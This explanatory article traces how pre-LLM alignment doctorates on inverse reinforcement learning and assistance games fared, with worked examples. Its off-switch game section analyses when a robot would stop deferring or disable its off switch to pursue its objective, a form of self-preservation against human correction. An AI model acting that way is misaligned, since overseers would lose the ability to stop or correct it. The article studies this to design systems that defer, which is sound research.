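# How AI safety doctoral projects fared when large language models arrived

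## Safety doctorates before large language models

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. A large part of the field concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. In the second half of the 2010s, a small number of doctoral students began theses on alignment and related problems. Most studied small systems built for a single task, such as programs that learned to play video games or networks that classified images. Between 2019 and 2022, while many of these students were still enrolled, AI research moved to large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained to predict text at large scale and then to follow instructions. Some of the students' work proved useful for the new systems, but some concerned kinds of systems that hardly anyone still built. Doctorates still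 take years and AI is still changing, so anyone who begins a long alignment project today runs a similar risk.

### What a doctorate commits a student to

Recipients of US computer science doctorates in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from starting the doctoral programme, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' official survey table *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*. British degrees are shorter. The University of Oxford's *DPhil in Computer Science*, for example, normally takes three to four years.

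The University of California, Berkeley, is a useful example because several of the best-documented safety doctorates come from there. Under the *EECS Graduate Handbook* (2024) of its department of electrical engineering and computer sciences (EECS), students have two semesters to look around before they name a permanent adviser, and a student who finds none cannot continue. The adviser supervises the research, decides when the thesis is ready and is the first person to ask about funding. After the first year, funding typically comes as a paid research post, which continues as long as the student makes good progress. Students may change adviser, and quite a few do so between the master's degree and the doctorate, but the department warns that it can be awkward to leave an adviser who has invested time and funds in them.

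A committee of four examiners, one from outside the department, then judges the plan in a qualifying examination, which students are supposed to take within six semesters. The examiners must believe that the student is likely to produce an acceptable dissertation. A thesis proposal is due by the end of the tenth semester, though computer science students usually combine the examination and the proposal by the end of their fourth year. According to UC Berkeley's *About the Program*, an earlier guide to the same degree, the proposal contains a summary of the research so far and detailed plans for the rest. In computer science, the dissertation usually gathers several conference papers under one theme.

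Oxford has fewer steps, but the student has less say over the first, because the department allocates the supervisor and cannot always meet a student's preference. Two assessors normally review the work at each of two points in the first three years, and two examiners hear the final defence. Students can change direction under either system, but it is harder later on, since the adviser's funds may not cover the new topic and the finished papers may not fit a new theme.

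Six years would not seem strange in biology or astrophysics. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, notes that a publishable result in those fields can take an entire doctorate, whereas experiments in AI are quick. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, told the site that even the fastest conferences need about three months to publish a paper, and compared three months at the frontier of AI to three years elsewhere. The ratio is rhetorical, but the dates of the move to LLMs, given below, support a milder version of it.

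### Reinforcement learning in one small example

Many of the theses used the language of reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

A robot starts on square 1 of a corridor of five squares, numbered 0 to 4, with a cup at each end. The *state* is the square the robot is on. In each state it can take one of two *actions*, a step left or a step right. The *reward function* gives each step a score, which is 1 for reaching the cup on square 0, 2 for reaching the cup on square 4, and 0 otherwise. The run ends when the robot reaches either cup. A *policy* is the rule that determines which action the robot takes in each state, such as "always step right".

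The *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the robot receives r₁ on its first step, r₂ on its second and so on, the run is worth

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The near cup is one step away, so going left is worth 1. The far cup is three steps away, so going right is worth 2γ². The best policy is to go right if γ = 0.9, which makes the far cup worth 1.62, but to go left if γ = 0.5, which makes it worth only 0.5. An agent in training learns its policy by trying actions and adjusting to the rewards it receives, without doing this arithmetic first. In deep RL, a neural network replaces the table of squares and moves, so the same method can work on the pixels of a video game.

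If there is a vase on square 3, the best policy with γ = 0.9 still goes through it, because the reward function doesn't account for vases. The designer can subtract 1 for entering square 3, which lowers the value of going right to 1.62 − 0.9 = 0.72, so the robot goes left. This penalty protects the vase but not the next object the designer forgets.

### What researchers expected, and the topics that followed

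In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. It combined neural networks, trained partly by RL, with an explicit search through possible sequences of moves. Daniel Filan, a safety researcher, recalls in *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 safety experts from 2023 and early 2024, that many people then thought the first generally intelligent system would look like AlphaGo. Deep RL often failed in practice, but it was the closest the field had to a general method, and training agents on ever larger collections of games and other simulated environments was one plausible route to general AI. Safety work also focused on RL agents. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, interviewed Jan Leike of DeepMind for its podcast, it introduced his field as the safety and alignment of RL agents.

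Safety researchers pictured AI as an agent with a fixed objective that would search for the highest-scoring actions. If the objective was slightly wrong, a more capable agent would produce a worse outcome. For example, if the objective ignored a vase standing in a robot's path down a corridor, a better planner would hit the vase more reliably. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that shaped many research plans, used a cleaning robot as its running example and listed side effects and the gaming of reward functions as problems.

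Thesis topics followed from this picture. In reward learning, a system tries to infer the right reward function from human behaviour, because designers may be unable to write it by hand. In an assistance game, the agent has to help a person without knowing that person's reward function. Researchers working on impact measures sought a general penalty for disturbing the world, so that nobody would need to list every object the agent should leave intact, such as a vase. Researchers in a related area asked whether agents with very different rewards would all tend to gather power.

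Theorists studied how much an agent's behaviour can reveal about its rewards. Someone who sees the robot walk away from the near cup, and assumes that it acts optimally with γ = 0.9, can conclude that the far cup's reward is at least 1.23 times the near cup's, but cannot work out the exact rewards. Other students worked on adversarial robustness (how systems hold up against inputs designed to make them fail) or interpretability (what goes on inside a network), neither of which depended on RL.

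Anyone who wanted such a topic needed a professor who would accept it, and for years few would. David Krueger, now a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, was already worried about human extinction when joining the deep learning group there in 2013. In *Diary of a Doomer*, a 2026 memoir in several parts, Krueger describes open mockery from almost everyone who heard the argument. By 2016, when Krueger was starting a doctorate, the response had become polite. *Concrete Problems* and the first AI safety workshop at a leading machine learning conference had given the subject some standing, though Krueger recalls that the prevailing opinion among researchers was still "You're wasting your time" or a gentler version of it. Krueger has also told Canadian members of parliament that researchers feared for their careers if they spoke about extinction.

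Other researchers give similar accounts. In *Notes from a talk originally given at my alma mater*, a researcher who later worked at UC Berkeley and Google DeepMind recalls changing doctoral advisers because the first thought human-level general AI was centuries away. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics viewed the safety community much as people view someone recruiting for a religion. Most of these researchers were involved in the dispute and are recalling it after events have favored their side, so their descriptions of the tone are harder to accept than the practical consequence. When one professor controls approval of the thesis and often the student's pay, a topic that most professors dismiss is open mainly to students who find a professor who takes it seriously.

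### The shift, 2019 to 2022

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It could write passable paragraphs but did little else reliably. GPT-3, released in mid-2020, was more than a hundred times larger and could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its input, although getting good results took specialised skill. In January 2022 OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a family of GPT-3 models that followed plain instructions. ChatGPT made such a model available to the general public on 30 November 2022, which alarmed language researchers in particular.

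Developers first train an LLM to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents, then train it further on examples of good answers to instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning adjusts the LLM towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers developed RLHF before these models existed, in 2017, for game-playing agents and simulated robots.

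LLMs differ from the earlier picture in some ways. Most of an LLM's early training is prediction, and nobody writes down a reward function over states of the world. It takes instructions in ordinary language and has already absorbed a great deal of text about what people value. In other ways, LLMs are closer to the earlier picture than they seemed in 2020. *Big Picture AI Safety* notes that AlphaGo and LLMs both add RL to a network that first learned from examples, and developers have since trained LLMs with much more RL. Expectations still shifted, with at least seven of the 17 people in *Big Picture AI Safety* thinking the first human-level AI would be roughly an LLM with additions, while four leaned towards something quite different.

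A student who entered a US programme in September 2018 and took the median time to finish would have graduated in spring 2024. GPT-2 appeared in the student's first year and GPT-3 at the end of the second. Berkeley's deadline for the qualifying examination would have fallen in spring 2021, when GPT-3 was about a year old. InstructGPT arrived in the fourth year and ChatGPT in the fifth, a few months before the deadline for a thesis proposal. By graduation, the field centred on large language models, which had barely existed when the student applied.

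The new systems also became too expensive for universities to build, so a student could not keep up with the field just by training the next model. According to Transformer, a handful of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which neural networks run) was enough to train a language model less than a decade ago, while a frontier model in 2025 needed more than 100,000.

At the same time, AI safety lost its stigma. According to Krueger, practical safety research had grown slowly for some years and then surged from 2020, because LLMs made the problem visible and made solving it commercially valuable. GPT-3 plainly had abilities that its users struggled to bring out, and getting a system to do what its users want is an alignment problem. For a while, Krueger remembers, it came up half a dozen times at every conference that students wanted to work on alignment but their professors called it a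 waste of time, a complaint also familiar from the early days of deep learning. From 2021, and more so in 2022, senior researchers began to approach Krueger with worries about extinction. Students already working on safety thus saw their subject gain standing while many of their methods no longer had anything to apply to.

### Four levels of survival

A thesis has several parts, and they can fare differently. It helps to separate four levels.

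| Level | What it covers | When it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The problem the student set out to solve | People still need an answer to it for LLMs |
| Formal framework | The definitions and the mathematical model | Researchers can usefully state problems about LLMs in its terms |
| Results | Theorems, algorithms, measurements | Researchers still use them or rely on them |
| Skills | What the student learned to do | The student applies them in later work |

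Work at any level has *carried over* if someone has applied it to LLMs. It is *stranded* if people have stopped using it because the systems it was about are no longer central.

Suppose a student had spent four years on the vase problem, using small grids like the corridor. The question would still matter, since an LLM with access to a company's files can also damage things that nobody thought to mention. The framework would be more doubtful, because it assumes a list of states, and nobody can list the states of a company's computers. A penalty tuned to five-square corridors would probably not transfer to LLMs. But the student would have learned to run experiments and write proofs.

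Stranded work can still be correct, just as a theorem stays true when its subject goes out of fashion. If only the student's skills remained useful, that gives little reason to prefer the project's topic over another, because almost any doctorate teaches skills. Survival of the framework or the results is stronger evidence for the choice of topic, because it depends on what the student chose to work on.

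### Limits of the evidence

The evidence about these doctorates comes from individual theses and papers, and from what the people who did them later wrote or said in interviews. Because it does not cover every safety doctorate, it cannot show how often projects failed. The official figure of 5.7 years covers all of computer science and includes only people who finished.

Public retrospectives come mostly from people who stayed in the field. Someone who left a safety doctorate in 2021 for a job outside the field has little reason to write about it. This probably makes the record too favourable, especially about whether skills remained useful, because the people who stayed are by definition those who found a use for theirs. The record may also be biased in the other direction, because researchers who changed topic have a motive to describe the old one as hopeless.

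Interview studies have the same problem. *Big Picture AI Safety* lists its own weaknesses: ease of contact influenced who took part, everyone approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older organisation that several participants criticised. Retrospectives also can't show what the same student would have achieved with another topic.

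## Inferring human values from behaviour: Rohin Shah and Lawrence Chan

Rohin Shah and Lawrence Chan both spent part of their Berkeley doctorates on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a method for inferring what people want from what they do. Both came to doubt that it could give an AI system the right values. However, developers train LLMs with a closely related method.

### From actions to wants

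In ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), the designer supplies a reward function and the agent finds a policy. A researcher using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with a person's behaviour and infers the reward function that explains it. An AI system could then pursue that reward, perhaps more competently than the person did.

This requires some assumption about how wants lead to actions. If the researcher assumes that people always choose the best action, a single slip rules out the true explanation. Most IRL work therefore assumes *noisy rationality*, in which better actions are more likely but not certain. The probability of an action a is

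P(a) ∝ exp(β × Q(a))

where Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking that action. The number β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. For a given β, people choose nearly at random between actions of similar value but seldom make expensive mistakes.

Suppose an office worker walks past a near café to a far one on nine mornings out of ten. Let the gap be how much more the worker values the far café than the near one, after allowing for the walk. Under noisy rationality, the odds of choosing the far café are exp(β × gap) to 1, so odds of nine to one mean that β × gap = ln 9, or about 2.2. The gap is then about 2.2 if β = 1, and about 4.4 if β = 0.5. Another year of observation would make the estimate of β × gap more precise, but it would not determine β or the gap separately.

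In both cases the worker prefers the far café. But the worker might be happier at the near one and wrongly believe that it opens late. In the extreme case, someone who tends to do the opposite of what they want has a negative β. With β = −1 the gap is −2.2, so the worker prefers the near café but still walks past it nine times out of ten. An observer who sees only where the worker walks cannot tell whether the worker prefers the far café or is making a mistake.

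### Why a simpler explanation is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They model a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, the procedure that turns wants into actions, including mistaken ones. The observed policy π is then p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π will do.

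A planner like that looks contrived, and scientists usually prefer simple explanations. The paper's main result is that this preference does not help find the right explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation of the worker's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, which sets a minimum length, and some absurd explanations come close to that minimum. In one, the worker wants nothing and follows a fixed routine. In another, whatever the worker does earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, so the worker never errs. A realistic account with all of a person's biases needs a longer program. Reversing both the wants and the planner in that account produces another of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite.

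The argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined precisely, and Armstrong and Mindermann call this part semi-formal. They conclude that an observer must add assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and cannot get these from observation. Even a perfectly rational agent's behaviour doesn't fully determine its reward, a limit that Joar Skalse later studied in detail. Watching such an agent in more environments narrows the possibilities, but this can fail when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is.

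Shah pointed out in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018) that people infer each other's aims every day. Some workable set of assumptions must therefore exist. Shah thought people use their own minds as a model of the other person's, which works less well across cultures. Shah's first project in AI safety tested whether a neural network could infer aims with fairly weak assumptions.

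### Shah's experiment on learning human mistakes

Shah started the doctorate in 2014 on program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs. According to *Rohin Shah*, a profile by Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Shah joined the centre in the fourth year after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important. Shah later recalled the original motive for the project on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research. The reasoning was that a superintelligent system would act to maximise some measure of value, so researchers needed to give it the right one. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looked like a natural way to find that measure, but people's systematic biases were an obstacle.

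Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who mistook the student's bad forecast for a preference for short-term pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An AI system trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

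The researchers needed to know the true rewards, so they simulated twelve demonstrators instead of using people. The demonstrators moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator planned perfectly. Five had biases: two overvalued immediate rewards, one looked only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident and one was underconfident. The other six were noisy versions of these. A neural network served as the planner, taking a map and a reward function and producing a policy.

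The team trained this network in two main ways. In the easier setting, it learned the demonstrator's mistakes from 7,000 grids with known rewards, and the team then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. In the harder setting, no rewards were known. The network first learned to imitate a perfect planner, and the team then adjusted the network and the rewards together until they matched the demonstrator's behaviour. The team scored the inferred rewards by how much true reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing them, as a share of the maximum possible.

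| Planner used to infer the rewards | Average over all 12 demonstrators | Perfect demonstrator only |
|---|---|---|
| Network that learned mistakes from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% |
| Network that began near perfect and then adjusted | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| Network that assumed noisy rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Network that assumed perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Network with no starting assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% |
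| Exact calculation instead of a network | 71.9% | 98.1% |

Learning the demonstrators' biases worked better on average than assuming the wrong ones. Without a starting assumption, the inferred rewards were no better than random, as the impossibility result would suggest. But the network planned inaccurately, and an exact calculation that did not model biases beat both learning methods on all six noise-free demonstrators. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using a network was much larger than the gain from learning biases. Their full results are more mixed, because the exact calculation scored below 10% on two of the noisy demonstrators. The experiment involved no real people, and each demonstrator made the same kind of mistake in every grid.

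By December 2018 Shah was less optimistic about IRL, partly because of this work. Shah told the Future of Life Institute that a powerful system that pursued people's present values forever would go wrong, even if it had those values right. For example, if software copies of people became possible, one person could make millions of copies and win every vote, and nobody had developed their idea of equality with that in mind. Patching IRL to allow for such changes felt to Shah like starting from "some fundamentally flawed paradigm". Shah preferred AI that does what people want now and adapts as their wants change.

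This was two months before GPT-2, so the arrival of language models does not explain the loss of confidence. In 2020 Shah said on the AXRP podcast that some way of inferring preferences would still be valuable, and praised assistance games as a formal account of helpfulness. But Shah doubted that the paper on biases would affect the alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

### Shah's dissertation: preferences in the state of the world

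In his dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah argues that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. A robot that enters a room can therefore learn their preferences from it without watching anybody. The robot is especially likely to learn what it should leave alone, which people tend to forget to mention.

Suppose that someone who didn't care about a vase would break it on half of all trips across the room. After ten trips the vase would survive with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. If the person took care to avoid it, its survival would be almost certain. An intact vase is thus strong evidence that the person cares about it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. For each candidate reward function θ, they computed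 the probability of the observed state s₀ by adding up every past that could have led to it:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | θ)

The algorithm assumes that people are noisily rational, and uses this assumption to calculate the probability of each possible past. It then picks the reward parameters θ that make the observed state most probable, and the robot combines this inferred reward with its instructions.

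The team tested the method in five toy worlds. In one, the robot avoided the vase on its way to a door. In another, it inferred from apples in a basket that it should pick more. In a third, the person had used up one of two batteries to keep a toy train running, and the robot delivered the second, even when its instructions did not mention the train. Two general penalties for changing the world failed that test because they treated use of the battery as damage. The method failed when the vase stood far from any route the person would have taken, since its survival then gave no evidence of whether the person cared about it. With the vase in the same place, the method succeeded if the robot was unsure where the person had started, because some possible routes then passed the vase.

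These worlds were small enough for a computer to check every possible past, and the researchers supplied both the laws of motion and the list of relevant features. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) used neural networks to remove some of these restrictions. Their algorithm worked backwards from a snapshot of a simulated robot to infer how it had got there. From a single snapshot, it learned fairly well how a two-legged "cheetah" balanced on its front leg, which simplified versions of the method could not do. On ordinary running, a much simpler rule that rewarded the robot for resembling the snapshot often did as well or better. When the cheetah had to run backwards, the simple rule scored 12,443 from one snapshot and the full method 5,730, against 13,361 for an agent trained on the true reward. Lindner and colleagues also found it hard to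 train networks that simulated the past accurately.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) made the idea part of a broader theory. In this theory, the state of a room is one of several kinds of human feedback, alongside explicit rewards and punishments, and the observer treats it as if the person had chosen it from all possible states. Shah also recognised that the inferred reward has a "status quo bias" towards leaving everything as it is, so a useful robot needs other information.

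The premise suits LLMs poorly. In a later interview on TalkRL, a reinforcement learning podcast, Shah explained the idea by imagining a machine that knows the laws of physics but nothing about human beings. An LLM starts closer to the opposite position, because its training text contains a vast amount about what people want. He also suggested that a language model might supply concepts for a reward function that no programmer could write by hand, such as irony. LLMs also learn from what people have left behind, in their case text, but they learn to predict it and need not infer the wants behind it.

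CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation* (2021) records that Shah had joined DeepMind's technical AGI safety team. When Shah surveyed the field as a sixth-year student in the talk *What's been happening in AI alignment*, the introduction described Shah as best known for the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research. The knowledge behind the newsletter was easier to apply to a new subject than an algorithm for small grids.

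### Chan's verdict: "basically useless"

Lawrence Chan began at Berkeley in autumn 2018, four years after Shah and only a few months before GPT-2. Around spring 2024, Chan published *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years*, a list of changed beliefs. In 2018, Chan expected advanced AI to search explicitly through possible plans, as AlphaGo did, and to learn mainly by RL. Chan also thought that progress required many new insights into intelligence, and expected human-level AI around 2050 to 2060. Given these views, Chan considered IRL for ambitious value learning one of the most important problems. Its aim was to learn human values so completely that a powerful system could safely act on them.

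Some of the technical work from this period is still interesting. *Human irrationality* (2021), a paper Chan co-wrote, shows that a person's mistakes can sometimes help an observer infer what they value. In one example, rewards of different sizes lie on either side of a dangerous hole. A rational person backs away whatever the rewards are, so the observer learns nothing about the rewards. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which one it is.

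Chan later wrote that "most of my work on this topic was basically useless". Chan did not argue for this directly in the post, but described several other changes of mind that bear on it. Ambitious value learning was meant to solve alignment well enough to hand control to a powerful AI, and Chan no longer expected anyone to do that without help from other AI systems. Simple techniques, which Chan had once dismissed, had worked much better than expected. Mathematical guarantees from academic machine learning had turned out too weak to be informative, and researchers had learned more from quick experiments. Chan had also thought the problem was that reward models were not intelligent enough to understand people, and had given little thought to whether an AI's concepts would match human ones, or to what happens when an observer sees only part of a situation.

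A commenter said these changes closely matched those of the typical Bay Area researcher worried about AI catastrophe, and Chan broadly agreed. That makes the post weaker as independent evidence. Chan may have had good reasons for concluding that IRL was a dead end, or may have changed views along with colleagues who were all reacting to the same events. The verdict is also about usefulness for preventing catastrophe, and the example of the hole is correct either way.

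By then Chan was confident that academia was the wrong place for Chan's research, and had ties to METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Chan had become more hopeful about such tests, interpretability and using AI to do alignment research. In 2018 Chan had expected to contribute mainly by proving theorems, but most of the value of the latest two years had come from technical writing and helping to finish projects, both of which Chan had once felt unsuited to.

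### What LLM training keeps and drops

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation in RL terms. The state is the text so far, and each action appends a word or word fragment to it. Only the reward function is missing, because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. Developers have to infer the reward function from human data, so Sun and van der Schaar count RLHF as a form of IRL.

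The data are usually comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, the standard assumption is that a person prefers A with probability

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is noisy rationality with two options and β = 1. If nine raters in ten prefer A, the difference in reward is 2.2, as it was for the cafés. In a newer method called direct preference optimisation, developers skip RLHF's separate reward model and train the LLM directly on the comparisons. The exponential formula appears a second time in this method, where it describes how the ideal LLM chooses its answers.

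LLM training therefore still aims to recover a reward from human choices and uses IRL's model of how people choose, but it mostly doesn't rely on observing people's everyday behaviour. Instead, raters compare answers on request, because judging two answers is easier than writing a good one. Researchers also infer rewards from example answers, which is closer to the older method, and for mathematics they can often check the result instead of using a learned reward model. The goal has also become much narrower than learning everything people value. Sun and van der Schaar use "alignment" to mean any training that gives an existing model particular capabilities.

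The formal framework thus carried over, but this does little to support Shah's or Chan's own results, because RLHF grew out of 2017 work on comparisons, which came before either of them had published the research described here. Sun and van der Schaar acknowledge that human data can be biased, and mention an alternative choice model named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists who made such biases famous. But the remedies they describe for reward models deal mainly with careless labels and disagreement between users, and do not include a learned model of people's planning mistakes like the one Shah tried to build.

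The question behind that attempt still applies to LLMs. A rater who picks a confident but false answer may value confidence, or may have missed the error. A reward model fitted to the choice will favour confident falsehoods either way, and more comparisons from the same rater won't show the developer which explanation is right.

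## Assistance games: from Dylan Hadfield-Menell to Cassidy Laidlaw

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a Berkeley doctoral student whose time there overlapped with Shah's and Chan's, objected to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because people behave differently when they know a machine is learning from them. They may, for example, explain what they are doing or point out things they would normally ignore. An assistance game is a mathematical model that allows for this. It has two players, a human and a machine, that share a reward function only the human knows.

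Hadfield-Menell finished his thesis on assistance games in summer 2021, after the release of GPT-3 and before that of ChatGPT. For years afterwards, researchers could solve only very small games, and critics dismissed the approach as irrelevant to modern AI. In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw, a later Berkeley doctoral student, and colleagues solved a far larger game. Other researchers have since built LLM assistants using the same framework.

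### One reward function, two players

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the model its original name, usually shortened to CIRL. In a CIRL game the human and the robot each have a set of actions, and their actions together change the state of the world. The reward for each step is

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the two players' actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. At the start, chance picks θ from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees the result. From then on, both players see the state and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward. The robot gains by learning about θ, and the human gains by teaching it, so nobody has to program either behaviour separately.

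An assistance game differs from watching and copying a person in two ways. Hadfield-Menell explained the simpler difference to Filan on the AXRP podcast in June 2021. If a robot watches someone's morning routine, infers a reward function and adopts it as its own, it will wash its own face and try to drink coffee. In an assistance game, the robot makes the coffee while the person is washing.

The other difference is harder to fix within ordinary IRL, which assumes that people act as if nobody were watching. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare supplies are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrated this drawback with an example in which a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or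 50 of each.

Suppose θ = 0.49. A person who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one item of each kind, the two are worth only 1.00, but the robot can infer that the person is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

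The team also simulated a robot that had to learn which parts of a map were valuable. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot estimated the rewards more accurately from demonstrations designed to teach than from efficient ones. A program chose the demonstrations, so the experiment did not test whether people teach this way.

Teaching also requires the robot to interpret the lesson correctly. In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a robot that helps a person who is still learning which of several options is best. The person's choices can give the robot all the information it needs if the two agree on a code, but the results can be arbitrarily bad if the robot decodes those choices by a different rule.

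### The off-switch game

An agent with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. Stuart Russell, one of Hadfield-Menell's advisers, put it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked whether this would change if the agent were uncertain about its objective.

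The robot in their game is considering an action. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or defer by announcing the action and waiting for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The human knows which value is correct.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
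|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a faultless human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot does best by deferring to the human, because the human stops the action only when it would do harm. A robot whose objective is to satisfy the human's preferences therefore has no reason to disable its off switch, even if it assigns a fairly high probability to the action being good.

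Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This falls below 2, the value of acting at once, when e exceeds 0.4, which is also the robot's own chance of being wrong. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot defers only as long as the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 95% sure stops deferring once the human errs more than 5% of the time, and a robot that is certain defers only to a human who never errs. The robot tolerates more human error when the possible loss is larger. If the bad outcome were −100 instead of −10, the robot that is 95% sure would defer until the human's error rate reached about 34%.

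Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replaced the fixed error rate with noisy rationality. They also let the robot's belief about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the robot's best alternative is then

σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here s measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its true value rises, and c is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. If the human pressed the switch at random, s would be 0 and deferring could only lose value. The formula also covers cases where the robot should not defer. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler's decisions carry little information.

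In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. A designer who made the robot extremely unsure to try to guarantee deference would therefore make it less useful.

The result depends on strong assumptions. One is that the robot already has the human's good as its goal, which is much of what alignment research is trying to achieve. Another is that the human is its only source of information about that goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. The robot's uncertainty also has to cover the right possibilities. A robot whose model leaves out something people care about, such as the vase in the corridor, may be confident when it should defer, and according to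 the thesis it can go on making mistakes indefinitely.

The central point has held up in later versions of the game. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) again found that a robot facing a fallible human leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. This implies that developers should avoid building AI systems on models that ignore uncertainty.

### The thesis and what its author claimed for it

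Hadfield-Menell began the doctorate working on robot motion planning. The thesis, supervised by Russell and Anca Dragan, combined several years of papers, including joint work with Chan. In it, Hadfield-Menell argued that an incomplete description of a goal puts a system in conflict with the people it works for. The main example was online recommendation, where systems that maximise clicks promote addictive or extremist material. Under fairly general conditions, optimising any fixed but incomplete measure of what people want can cause unlimited losses. The argument seems to apply equally to a reward model fitted to raters' choices, although the thesis was not about LLMs.

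On the podcast that June, Hadfield-Menell described assistance games as mainly a tool for analysis. Designing a current system as the solution to an assistance game would not by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk, because available methods could not track uncertainty about goals well enough for a system powerful enough to be dangerous. Hadfield-Menell expected the theory to show which research was worth doing, and named estimating uncertainty as a priority. The larger motivation, how people could communicate their goals to very advanced systems, could not have passed peer review in 2015.

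Hadfield-Menell made these modest claims more than a year before ChatGPT, so he was not retreating because of LLMs. According to a short Boston University profile, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, he is now an associate professor at MIT and runs a group that studies learning from human feedback, the internals of AI models, and how society can oversee AI.

### The 2023 dispute over relevance

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose wrote that most people now saw Russell's assistance-game agenda as largely irrelevant to modern deep learning. Belrose supported this with links to writing by Shah and by Alex Turner, a safety researcher whose doctorate was on side effects and power-seeking. Filan followed the links and found that neither supported the claim. Turner had criticised CIRL on other grounds, and Shah replied that Belrose had misdescribed Shah's view. When Filan asked Turner, Turner said with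 moderate confidence that assistance games were mostly irrelevant, and let Filan post the answer. Filan disagreed, seeing no reason why deep learning could not be used for this kind of work.

Shah replied by separating what an AI system should do from how to make it do that. Assistance games answer the first question. They specify that a system should behave like an assistant instead of pursuing its own goals. Deep learning is an answer to the second question. Assistance games and deep learning are therefore compatible, and Shah had already co-written a paper that used deep reinforcement learning to solve assistance games.

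ChatGPT and its competitors behave much like assistants, which Shah counted as a successful prediction. But Shah thought CHAI's work on CIRL had probably done little to bring this about, so the research looked less useful in hindsight. Shah considered getting systems to do what their designers intend the more urgent problem, worked mostly on that, and was mildly against further work on assistance games.

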